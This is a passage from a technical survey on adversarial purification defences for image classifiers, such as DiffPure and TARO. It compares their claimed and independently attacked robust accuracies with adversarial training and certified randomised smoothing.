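$$x\;\leftarrow\;x+\tfrac12\beta(t)\,\bigl[x+2\,s(x,t)\bigr]\,h+\sqrt{\beta(t)\,h}\;z .$$

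3. Give the result to the unmodified classifier.

In step 2, the score moves the image toward higher probability density, the term with x reverses the gradual shrinking of the original image, and z keeps the noise at the right level for the next step. The result is a sharp image drawn at random from those that could have produced the noisy one, so two runs on the same input give different results. It isn't the nearest natural image, so the 2‖δ‖ bound doesn't apply.

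For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1 against L-infinity attacks. With the usual schedule, in which β rises from 0.1 to 20, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 43 grey levels in each colour value. The attacker can change each value by at most 8, so the noise seems to hide the perturbation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the assumption as treating the adversarial signal as noise. Nie and colleagues support this with a theorem that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and adversarial images, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, never increases as both receive more noise.

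That theorem doesn't show that the noise at t* is enough. A perturbation at the full limit has length 1.74, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.17 in any single direction, including that of the perturbation. The noisy versions of the clean and attacked images are therefore about ten standard deviations apart, and someone who knew the original image and the perturbation could distinguish the two versions almost without error. Making them hard to distinguish would take noise of over 400 grey levels, which would destroy a CIFAR-10 picture.

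Most of the correction must therefore come from the denoiser. In the plane, it removes any displacement off the line, whether from noise or from an attacker. For photographs, the added noise probably helps by putting the attacked image about as far from the manifold as the noisy images the network was trained on. The noise has a total length of about 9.4, and a perpendicular perturbation of 1.74 increases the displacement to only 9.6. The defence thus also depends on the denoiser removing displacement in the attacker's direction as effectively as in a random one, which the theorem doesn't establish.

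Too much noise removes the content as well. The theorem applies equally to cats and trucks, whose distributions also approach each other, and at some point the denoiser may turn one into the other. Nie and colleagues give a bound on the distance between the clean image and the purified one:

$$\lVert\hat x-x\rVert\;\le\;\lVert\delta\rVert+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_1+\gamma\,C_2,\qquad \gamma=\tfrac12\int_0^{t^*}\!\beta(u)\,du .$$

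C₁ depends on the number of coordinates and the desired probability, and C₂ on the largest length of the score. The last two terms grow with t*, which reflects the harm done by adding noise. The bound doesn't capture any benefit of noise, since it is smallest at t* = 0, where there is no purification. It is also very loose. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, the second term alone exceeds 13, several times the length of the perturbation.

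In the experiments, accuracy on clean images falls steadily as t* increases, while accuracy under attack first rises and then falls. With one CIFAR-10 classifier, clean accuracy was 91.03% at t* = 0.075 and 89.02% at t* = 0.1, compared with about 95% for ordinary networks without a purifier. The best t* depended on the attack, but a defender has to choose t* without knowing which attack will come. The best value was 0.1 for L-infinity attacks, 0.15 for attacks that slightly warp the image, and 0.075 for L2 attacks of size 0.5. One sentence in the paper swaps the L-infinity and L2 values, but this contradicts the paper's main tables and its own explanation.

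For a face classifier that detects glasses, Nie and colleagues used a t* of 0.4 or 0.5. Larger pictures can tolerate more noise because a feature such as a pair of glasses covers many pixels, and the noise averages out over them. Nie and colleagues note that purification takes too long for real-time use, and that the diffusion model is sensitive to colour, so it can't repair changes to an image's colours.

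### Using the victim model as a guide

A purifier can use the victim model instead of a separate model of images if the victim model already contains the necessary information. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (Wu, Jang and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a good model should be confident on the class manifolds and unsure far from them. An earlier version of the paper, *Manifold Assumption and Defenses Against Adversarial Perturbations*, states this as a postulate. If it holds, a purifier can return an input to the manifold by looking for a nearby point where the model is confident.

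Ordinary networks violate the postulate, since they label noise confidently. Wu and colleagues also tested it near photographs. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched within an L-infinity distance of about 8/255 for a point that the model mislabeled with at least 90% confidence. They found such a point for 277 images with an ordinary network, but for only 26 with an adversarially trained one.

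A short proof explains the difference. Adversarial training tries to reduce the average of the worst loss near each image. Call this average ρ. If the model gives a wrong label a probability of at least q somewhere near an image, then the correct label has at most 1 − q there, and the usual loss is at least −log(1 − q). This can't happen for too many images without raising the average:

$$\text{share of images with such a point}\;\le\;\frac{\rho}{-\log(1-q)} .$$

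For ρ = 0.5, at most 22% of images can get a wrong label with 90% confidence, and at most 11% with 99% confidence. The limit is 72% for wrong labels with a bare majority, so even moderately successful adversarial training rules out many confident errors but still allows many unsure ones.

Wu and colleagues purify an input by searching within a small radius of it, once for each of the ten labels, for the point where the model gives that label the highest probability. They keep whichever of the ten points the model classifies with the most confidence. Each search is a targeted adversarial attack, used here for defence. The search radius and the attacker's perturbation limit must together stay within the distance at which the model's confidence is still informative.

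Wu and colleagues attacked 1,000 images toward each of the nine wrong labels, with a limit of 0.010, and changed the label in 352 of the 9,000 cases. Purification corrected 94 of these but introduced 27 new errors, leaving 285, a modest gain. They stress that the correct label was among the two most confident points in over 99% of the 9,000 cases, but the attack had failed to change the label in 96% of them, which makes this figure less impressive. They also found that confidence became much less informative near the limit of 0.030, the size used in the network's adversarial training.

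Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroPur*, use the victim model differently. They treat the space of its embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes just before choosing a label, as an approximation of the image manifold. In their plots of embeddings, an attack moves an image away from the natural images, and blurring the attacked image moves it partly back. ZeroPur has two stages:

1. Blur the current image and compute the embeddings of the image and its blurred copy. Change the image slightly so that its embedding becomes more similar to that of the copy. Repeat this several times, within a fixed limit on the total change.
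2. Take the direction in which the embedding has moved, and change the attacked image so that its embedding moves as far as possible in that direction.

This requires no training, but it changes what "manifold" means. Every input has an embedding, even static, so having one doesn't make an image natural. The blurring is also hard to reconcile with *DRIFT*, which gives strong blur as an example of an off-manifold change. Both can be right if a little blur removes more of the perturbation than of the photograph. Liu and colleagues use the blurred copy only to set the direction of the move, because the classifier can't recognise an image that is blurred too much. Their plots are weak evidence about distances to a manifold, since they were made with t-SNE, which doesn't preserve distances between far-apart points.

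### Training the classifier with the purifier

The purifiers described so far mostly leave the classifier unchanged, so it can be fragile at the points they produce. In *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead train a classifier and an autoencoder together. An encoder turns the image into a short code, a decoder reconstructs the image from the code, and the classifier takes only the code as input. They want the label to match what a person would see in the reconstruction.

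With this agreement, Yang and colleagues derive a version of the 2‖δ‖ argument that allows for reconstruction error. Suppose people give the same label to every image within a distance r of x, and the autoencoder reconstructs x with an error κ smaller than r. If the attacker and the purifier each move the image by at most (r − κ)/2, the purified image is within r − κ of x. If its own reconstruction error is at most κ, its reconstruction is within r of x, so people give it the same label as x and the classifier labels it correctly. A suitable purified image always exists, because the purifier could restore x by undoing the attack exactly.

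When κ is zero, the guarantee covers attacks as large as r/2, the same as for exact projection. It shrinks quickly as κ grows. For MNIST, Yang and colleagues put r at about 85 grey levels in L-infinity, where κ is the autoencoder's largest error in any single pixel. If that error is 45 levels, the guarantee covers attacks of up to 20 levels, and if it is more than 85, there is no guarantee.

The assumption that labels and reconstructions agree is the less secure one, since no one has a formula for what people see. Yang and colleagues approximate this agreement through training. Their autoencoder is variational, so its encoder returns a probability distribution over codes. They train it to maximise the ELBO, a lower bound on the logarithm of the image's probability, while keeping the classification loss low. The ELBO is higher when reconstructions are accurate and codes are typical of the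 training distribution. To purify an input, they start from a small random change and repeatedly adjust the image to raise the ELBO, within a fixed limit. This method searches for good reconstructions, as projection does, and also moves the image toward higher probability.

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, train the autoencoder A first, on clean images, and then freeze it. They place it in front of the classifier F during adversarial training, which solves

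$$\min_{F}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \text{loss}\bigl(F(A(x+\delta)),\,y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The classifier learns from the autoencoder's outputs, including its reconstructions of attacked images. This is a stronger form of the retraining that Samangouei and colleagues tried with reconstructions of clean images.

The word "projection" in the title is too strong, though. For CIFAR-10, the autoencoder has three layers, each with three filters of 3 × 3 pixels, and no bottleneck. It has about 250 adjustable numbers, and each output pixel depends only on a 7 × 7 patch of the input. Such a network can smooth an image or shift its colours, but it can't represent what makes a picture of a truck natural. Li and colleagues show that certain averages inside the classifier become more similar for attacked and clean images, and they take this as evidence that the autoencoder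 moves the attacked images toward the clean ones. These averages describe the classifier's features, so they don't measure distance to the manifold. Li and colleagues also say that the autoencoder must stay hidden from the attacker.

### Deterministic purification

Random noise makes a purifier hard to evaluate, because an attack may fail only through bad luck with the noise. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, propose a purifier that always returns the same output for the same input. It uses the denoiser D_σ from Tweedie's formula to measure how well an image x survives the addition and removal of noise:

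$$R(x;\sigma)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\;\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert x-D_\sigma(x+\sigma\Xi)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

PurSAMERE searches within a fixed L2 distance of the input for the image with the lowest R. It estimates the average from a fixed set of noise samples, which removes the randomness, and repeats the search with smaller and smaller σ.

Simply following the score uphill would stop wherever the score is zero, which includes saddle points, where the density rises in some directions and falls in others. Expanding R for small σ shows why it is a better guide. For a smooth density p,

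$$R(x;\sigma)\approx n+\sigma^2\Bigl(\lVert\nabla\log p(x)\rVert^2+2\,\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2\log p(x)\Bigr),$$

where the trace is the sum of the second derivatives in all n directions. The first term in the brackets is smallest where the density is level. The second is most negative where the density falls away steeply on all sides. Near a thin manifold, it falls steeply in every normal direction, so a low R favours images on the manifold as well as those near a peak. Hoang and colleagues accordingly describe their method as a hybrid of projection and density ascent.

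This analysis concerns the true score, but the purifier uses a learned one, whose errors can create false minima of R. Hoang and colleagues expect these to be narrow, so they minimise the highest value of R within a small ball around a point, rather than R at the point itself, which excludes narrow dips. Their proof that the method recovers a peak requires further assumptions about the learned score and requires the peak to lie within the search radius. Because the noise samples are fixed, an attacker who knows them can compute exactly what the purifier will return for any input, so chance variation in the noise can't inflate the measured robustness.

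## Does purification withstand an attacker who knows of it?

An attacker who knows about a purifier looks for an input that the classifier still mislabels after purification. Some early results, such as PixelDefend's, do not show whether such inputs exist, because the attacks targeted only the classifier.

### The purifier and the classifier as one system

Let P be the purifier and F the victim model. The label that comes out is F(P(x)), so the combined system has label regions of its own:

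$$\{x : F(P(x))=i\}=P^{-1}(R_i).$$

The right-hand side is the set of all inputs that P moves into the victim model's region Rᵢ. This set can have a very different shape from Rᵢ, and an attack succeeds whenever the set for a wrong label comes within ε of the image.

In the earlier example in the plane, where the classifier returns the sign of x₁ + 10x₂, exact projection onto the data line turns the combined boundary into the vertical line x₁ = 0, which is 1 away from the data point (1, 0) instead of 0.1. If the purifier only halves x₂, the combined boundary is x₁ + 5x₂ = 0, which is about 0.2 away. The shortest attack on the bare classifier then fails. It moves the point to about (0.99, −0.10), which the purifier changes to (0.99, −0.05), and the classifier labels that point correctly. The purifier would therefore get a perfect score on a test that used only such attacks, but an attacker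 who allows for the halving needs a step only about twice as long.

A purifier P can defeat every attack built against the classifier F alone and still move the decision boundary very little. How far the boundary moves depends on both P and F, and only attacks on the two combined can measure it.

### Why gradients can mislead

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so a defence can look strong only because its gradients are useless. For example, if a purifier rounds every colour value to the nearest of 16 levels, a tiny change to the input almost never changes the output. The gradient of the purifier and classifier together is then zero almost everywhere, and an attack that follows it never changes the image, even though the wrong label regions may be as close as before. JPEG compression, which some defences use as a purifier, contains a rounding step of this kind.

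Randomness causes a different problem. If the purifier adds fresh noise on every run, the gradient may point in a very different direction from one run to the next. Averaging the gradient over several runs gives a better estimate of the direction that works on average. An attack that averages too few runs makes the defence look stronger than it is.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named such problems "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. They re-examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven, including PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. When a step had no useful gradient, they substituted the gradient of a similar smooth function, and for random defences they averaged over the randomness. Researchers still use both methods to test purifiers, though later tests showed that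 the first works badly on diffusion models.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes another reason gradients are hard to compute through diffusion purifiers. A purifier that runs a deep network hundreds of times in a row amounts to a network with thousands of layers. Gradients can shrink to nothing or blow up as they pass back through so many layers, and storing the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. With 16 CIFAR-10 images, an earlier method needed about 39 gigabytes for 20 denoising steps and could not run 30. *DiffAttack* reduced this to about 4 gigabytes for 1,000 steps. Before that, people testing long purifiers had to use approximate gradients or test a shortened version.

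### DiffPure's accuracy under successive tests

DiffPure's measured robustness depends heavily on the quality of the test. The table gives its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255.

| Attack | Test images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues' own, 2022 | 512 | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim's, 2023 | 512 | 51.13% |
| DiffAttack, 2023 | 512 | 45.31% |
| ADBM's, 2024 | 512 | 45.83% |

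The last row comes from *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which also lists the first two figures for comparison. With 512 images, chance can shift such a figure by about four points either way, so the last two rows are indistinguishable. The gap of about 25 points between them and the first claim is far too large to be chance. Doubling the length of the attack, or the number of runs it averaged, did not lower Li and colleagues' figure further. This suggests that gradient attacks of this type cannot lower it much more, though a different type might.

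The same comparison includes a test that replaces the purifier's gradient with that of a function that leaves the image unchanged. DiffPure scores 81.40% on this test. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because the substitute gradient is wrong for diffusion purifiers, which make larger, structured changes even to clean images. The substitute is roughly right for simple filters and JPEG compression because they return something close to their input.

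A common check for obfuscated gradients is whether an attack without gradients does better than one with them, which would mean something is wrong with the gradients. DiffPure would have passed this check. Kang and colleagues ran two gradient-free attacks on it with a smaller classifier and measured accuracies of about 83%, well above the 70.64% that Nie and colleagues had claimed for that classifier under a gradient attack. Yet DiffAttack reduced the accuracy to 46.88%.

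Accuracy falls similarly with other purifiers and datasets. GDMP is a variant of DiffPure that keeps the purified image close to its input. Its claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.10%, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured 40.97% when they attacked it with exact gradients on 1,024 images. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, a ResNet-50 classifier and 512 images, DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 40.93% to 28.13%.

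Liu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy falls when the same attack is run more thoroughly. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.04% when the attack used one run of the purifier for each gradient and 55.96% when it averaged ten. An attack with ten times as many steps and twice as many runs lowered it to 48.93%. On ImageNet, the same increase in effort reduced a diffusion purifier's accuracy from 46.92% to 35.31%. The larger test took about seven days on eight graphics cards for 1,024 images. The computation required is one reason many published figures rest on a few hundred images or on weaker attacks.

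A single accuracy figure can also overstate the robustness of a random defence. Suppose the system labels an attacked image correctly on 90% of runs. If the attacker can submit that image ten times, and the defence draws new noise each time, the chance of at least one wrong label is 65%.

### An attacker who knows the random draws

Even under the stronger attacks, DiffPure classifies close to half of the images correctly, while the classifier alone gets none right. According to the manifold account, this is because purification moves the attacked image back toward natural images. Liu and colleagues suspected that much of the protection comes from the randomness, because an attacker can't tell which way to push the image if the noise changes on every run.

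To separate the two effects, they gave the attacker the exact random numbers that a DiffPure-style purifier would use in the final test. This purifier draws random numbers to add noise to the image and again at every denoising step. The purifier itself stayed the same, but the attacker could now treat it as a deterministic function.

| What the attacker knows besides the networks | Robust accuracy |
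|---|---|
| None of the random draws | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise used during denoising | 35.25% |
| All random draws | 16.80% |

DiffPure loses almost two thirds of its robust accuracy when the attacker knows all its random draws. Knowing only the initial noise makes little difference, although the usual explanation is that DiffPure relies mainly on that noise to wash out the perturbation. A second purifier, which draws random numbers only at the start and then denoises deterministically, loses nearly all its robustness once the attacker knows the initial noise.

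This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the purifier returns inputs to the right place on the manifold. Exact projection involves no randomness, so an attacker would gain nothing from knowing the random draws. Once the draws are fixed, the purifier is a single function. If that function returned every slightly altered image to its original or close to it, the classifier would nearly always label the result correctly. But for most images, some small change makes the function output an image that the classifier mislabels.

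The test doesn't show what that something is. It may be an image slightly off the manifold, where the classifier is fragile, or a natural-looking picture of the wrong class, since a diffusion purifier's output is partly random. Random errors of the second kind can't be very common, because accuracy on clean images is still 85.94% after purification, but an attacker who knows the random draws can look for them. People would have to label the purified images to tell the two cases apart.

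The remaining 16.80% is evidence of some real purification. The randomness also still has some value, since an attacker normally has no access to the draws unless the seed of the random number generator leaks. Liu and colleagues also gave an attacker 128 possible sets of draws to attack all at once. The average loss rose much less than when the attacker knew the one set in use, so a change that works well for one set works less well across many. They conclude that no direction is effective against all draws, but that goes beyond the evidence, since this experiment used only a single gradient step on 128 images. The longer attacks, made without access to the draws, found changes that fool the system on about half of the images.

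### Training purifiers on attacks

The test with known random draws suggests that a denoiser trained on random noise only partly removes displacement in the directions an attacker would choose. If that is the weakness, including adversarial perturbations in the denoiser's training should help.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion models to remove a mixture of random noise and perturbations designed to mislead a classifier. This raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11% under their shorter attack and from 48.93% to 55.76% under the longer one. Accuracy also rose when the attacker knew the random draws, so the improvement doesn't come only from keeping them hidden. Li and colleagues trained their purifier to map noisy attacked images directly to the clean originals and report an average gain of 4.4 points over DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

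Liu and colleagues compared pictures generated by their models with real ones, using a standard distance between the statistics of the two collections, where lower values mean more realistic pictures. The distance was 3.2 for the original model, 3.5 after fine-tuning on clean images, and 5.2 after fine-tuning with perturbations. The model fine-tuned with perturbations is the better purifier, but it is a somewhat worse model of natural images. If a purifier's protection came only from modeling where natural images lie, better purifiers should also be better models of those images. Training on the attacker's directions helped here, which is the idea behind adversarial training.

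### Response maps from July 2026

Wang and colleagues looked at what purifiers do to individual pixels. They purified a clean image, then added random noise that shifted every colour value up or down by 16 grey levels and purified the result. They repeated this with five noise patterns, averaged ten purification runs each time, and sorted the locations in the picture into three kinds:

- At a purified location, the output stays within 2 grey levels of its value for the clean image, whatever the noise.
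- At a smooth location, the output always shifts by more than that, but in the same direction even when the noise there changes sign.
- All other locations are sensitive, since their output still depends on the noise.

Relatively few locations counted as purified, and many as smooth, on the maps for filters, compression and diffusion purifiers. Wang and colleagues conclude that purification rarely restores the original input and mostly redirects the perturbation into a stable shift.

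Exact projection would produce a very different map. On a flat 100-dimensional manifold in the space of 224 × 224 colour images, it would leave about 0.4 grey levels of the 16 at a typical location, so nearly the whole map would count as purified. The observed maps are therefore some evidence that these purifiers do not act like projection, even for random noise.

The evidence is limited, however. The comparison is with the purified version of the clean image, so the maps don't measure distance to the clean image itself or to the manifold. They also use random noise instead of attacks, and the conclusion comes from looking at the maps, not from a count. For random purifiers, some of the smooth locations may be an artefact, because all five differences share the same ten-run average for the clean image, and any chance error in that average shifts all five in the same direction.

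### Attacks that carry over between purifiers

The main experiment in the same paper tests whether keeping the purifier secret from the attacker helps. Some defences rely on such secrecy, including MagNet and the small autoencoder from *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*. Wang and colleagues built attacks against one fast diffusion purifier, then ran the same altered images through eight other purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50. They used 500 ImageNet-style photographs and limited the alterations to 4/255.

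The system mislabelled between 58.0% and 96.2% of the altered images, depending on the purifier, and 79.5% on average over the eight purifiers. (The paper's average of 80.4% also includes the classifier without a purifier.) With DiffPure, it mislabelled 4.8% of clean images, 6.0% of images altered to fool the classifier alone, and 63.6% of images altered to fool the other purifier. So a purifier that looks almost perfect against an ordinary attack can fail against one prepared for a different purifier.

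All the systems shared a classifier that the attacker knew, which presumably makes it easier for attacks to transfer between them. The shared classifier can't be the whole explanation, because attacks built against a simple averaging filter in front of the same classifier gave DiffPure an error rate of only 7.4%. The diffusion purifiers seem to fail to remove similar perturbations. Keeping the purifier secret, or switching between several at random, therefore adds less protection than one would hope.

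### DiffBreak and TARO

The attacks described so far limit how much each colour value may change. DiffBreak (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) instead limits the perceptual distance, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people. It also favours broad, gradual changes over pixel-level noise. According to *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), such changes stay closer to the statistics of natural images, so a denoiser is less likely to remove them. The manifold picture predicts this weakness, since projection onto the manifold doesn't undo changes along it.

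In a CIFAR-10 test with a DiffBreak attack, Wesego and Rooshenas measured 0.0% robust accuracy for two diffusion baselines, a version of DiffPure and a purifier that denoises in a single step. The test used 64 images and three trials. With so few images, the true accuracy could be as high as about 5%, which would still be a complete failure. The 0.0% result can't be compared with DiffPure's 46% at 8/255 because the two attacks limit different things. When Wang and colleagues restricted DiffBreak to the same perceptual distance as their own attack and tested it on a purifier it had not been built against, DiffPure's error rate was 53.0% under DiffBreak and 63.6% under their attack. DiffBreak's advantage may therefore depend on how large a change it is allowed and on direct access to the purifier.

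TARO is a purifier. It repeatedly adjusts the image toward a combination of versions denoised at different noise levels, so that the high levels suppress the perturbation and the low ones preserve detail. Its inventors, Wesego and Rooshenas, report 90.10% in the DiffBreak test for a variant that also contains a model of adversarial perturbations trained on generated attacks. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 80% to 95%.

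TARO's other results depend heavily on the test. In the main test, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the attack approximates the gradient with a single step through the whole purification, and the plain version with two noise levels has a robust accuracy of 88.27%. The same version drops to 71.09% in a test that uses gradients through the full process, a different attack algorithm and 128 images. The variant with the perturbation model stays at about 87% in both tests. The plain version's drop resembles the early history of DiffPure, where a better gradient also removed much of the claimed accuracy. Independent researchers would have to attack both versions before anyone could rely on the higher figures.

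The choice of attack matters too. Against L2 changes of size 0.5, the plain version reaches only 69.21%, and adding a penalty on disagreement between noise levels raises this to 88.99%. Wesego and Rooshenas acknowledge that the settings must be chosen carefully for each kind of attack. This weakens a main argument for purification, that one purifier should work against attacks nobody planned for.

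### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training is the natural comparison, because it also aims at correct labels under attack and has held up against adaptive attacks better than most alternatives. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wesego and Rooshenas list three adversarially trained networks from 2020 to 2022 with robust accuracies between 64.95% and 66.01%. Salvatore and colleagues examined 18 networks from the RobustBench ranking in March 2026, including a newer one that reaches 71.07%. DiffPure's 46% is well below all of these, though its accuracy on clean images is slightly higher than that of the three older networks, at about 90% compared with about 88%.

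RobustBench's main ranking excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each input, so it doesn't settle how newer purifiers compare. The exclusion is justified because the ranking relies on a standard set of attacks that are unreliable for such defences. Liu and colleagues found that a programming error in the version of that attack set meant for random defences made diffusion purifiers look stronger than they are. TARO's 88% comes from a less reliable test than RobustBench's 71% for adversarial training, so the two figures don't establish that TARO is more robust.

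NADD, a purifier from January 2026, has a claimed robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255. This is much higher than DiffPure's 28.13% under DiffAttack, but close to the 46.92% of the purifier that lost more than 11 points when the attack ran longer. A claim in this range needs to be tested with a similarly long attack before it can count as progress.

Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of adversarial training and purification on ImageNet-style images. At 4/255, a direct attack fooled four adversarially trained networks on 14.2% to 42.0% of the images they had labelled correctly. The purifiers in the same paper failed on 58.0% to 96.2% of images under an attack built against a different purifier. The comparison somewhat favours adversarial training, because the attack on the trained networks had only a quarter as many steps. Selecting images that the networks had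 labelled correctly also hides any loss of accuracy on clean images. But the comparison favours the purifiers in another respect, because only the attack on the trained networks had full access to its target.

Purification still has two practical advantages. It works with an existing classifier without retraining, and in principle it doesn't depend on a particular kind of attack. Li and colleagues report that their purifier is much more robust than adversarially trained networks against kinds of attack those networks had not seen in training. However, the purifier had been trained on adversarial noise, so this is an advantage of a hybrid method and not of a pure model of natural images.

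### Voting over noisy copies

All the accuracies above are only upper bounds. Randomised smoothing instead proves that no attack within a certain distance can work. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combine it with a diffusion model:

1. Make many copies of the input and add different normal noise, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, to each one.
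2. Remove the noise from each copy with a single step of the diffusion model.
3. Classify all the results with an ordinary classifier and return the most frequent label.

The components are nearly the same as in DiffPure, but DiffPure returns the label from a single random draw. Liu and colleagues point out that the labels from one fixed draw can change abruptly when the input changes slightly, while the average over many draws varies smoothly. Using only one denoising step makes little difference to robust accuracy, at least for DiffPure-style defences. With a deterministic denoiser, Li and colleagues measured 41.41% for one step and 41.21% for a hundred.

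Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the most common label A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote then returns A for every input within an L2 distance R of x, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Bigr)$$

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. To see why, collect all noisy inputs that the denoiser and classifier together label A. This set may have any shape, but it contains the noisy copy of x with probability p_A. Now move the centre of the noise by δ. Of all sets with probability p_A, the one that loses the most is a half-space whose flat edge is perpendicular to δ and lies ahead in the direction of the move. For a half-space, the new probability is easy to compute, so for any set it is at least

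$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

By the same argument, the probability of any other label rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Label A remains the most probable as long as the lower bound on its probability exceeds this upper bound, which holds when ‖δ‖ < R.

In the worst case, the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.25, it is 0.32 when 90% of noisy copies get label A and 0.58 when 99% do. In practice one has to estimate p_A from a sample, and the sample's size limits the radius one can claim. If all the sampled copies get label A, that radius is about 0.62 for 1,000 copies and about 0.95 for 100,000, both with 99.9% confidence.

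The proof assumes nothing about natural images, so it applies to static as well as photographs. It treats the denoiser and classifier together as a black box that assigns labels to noisy inputs, and it uses only the known distribution of the noise. If the diffusion model described the manifold poorly, or if there were no manifold, fewer noisy copies would get the right label. The radius R would shrink, or the vote would go to a wrong label, but the label would still be guaranteed to stay the same within R.

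In the plane example without the denoiser, noisy copies of (1, 0) fall on the correct side of x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 with probability Φ(0.1/σ), so the certified radius is 0.1, the distance to that boundary. If the denoiser first returns each copy to the data line, only the noise along the line matters, so the probability rises to Φ(1/σ) and the radius to 1. Both certificates are valid, but using knowledge of the manifold makes the radius ten times as large.

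Certified accuracy is the share of test images that get the correct label with a certified radius of at least a given size. Carlini and colleagues reached 71% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, using a diffusion model and a classifier that others had already trained. This was 14 percentage points above the best earlier result.

This figure is much higher than DiffPure's 28.13% on ImageNet, but the two limits on the attacker are very different. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over 150,528 colour values, is about a third of a grey level per value. An L-infinity limit of 4/255 lets an attacker change every value by four levels, for a total L2 change of about 6.1, twelve times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly is about 2.3 grey levels per value, compared with the usual limit of 8. A larger σ allows a larger radius but destroys more of the picture, so fewer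 copies get the right label.

The vote is also slow, because it requires classifying many noisy copies. Li and colleagues consider this a great obstacle to practical use, so they work on an ordinary purifier.
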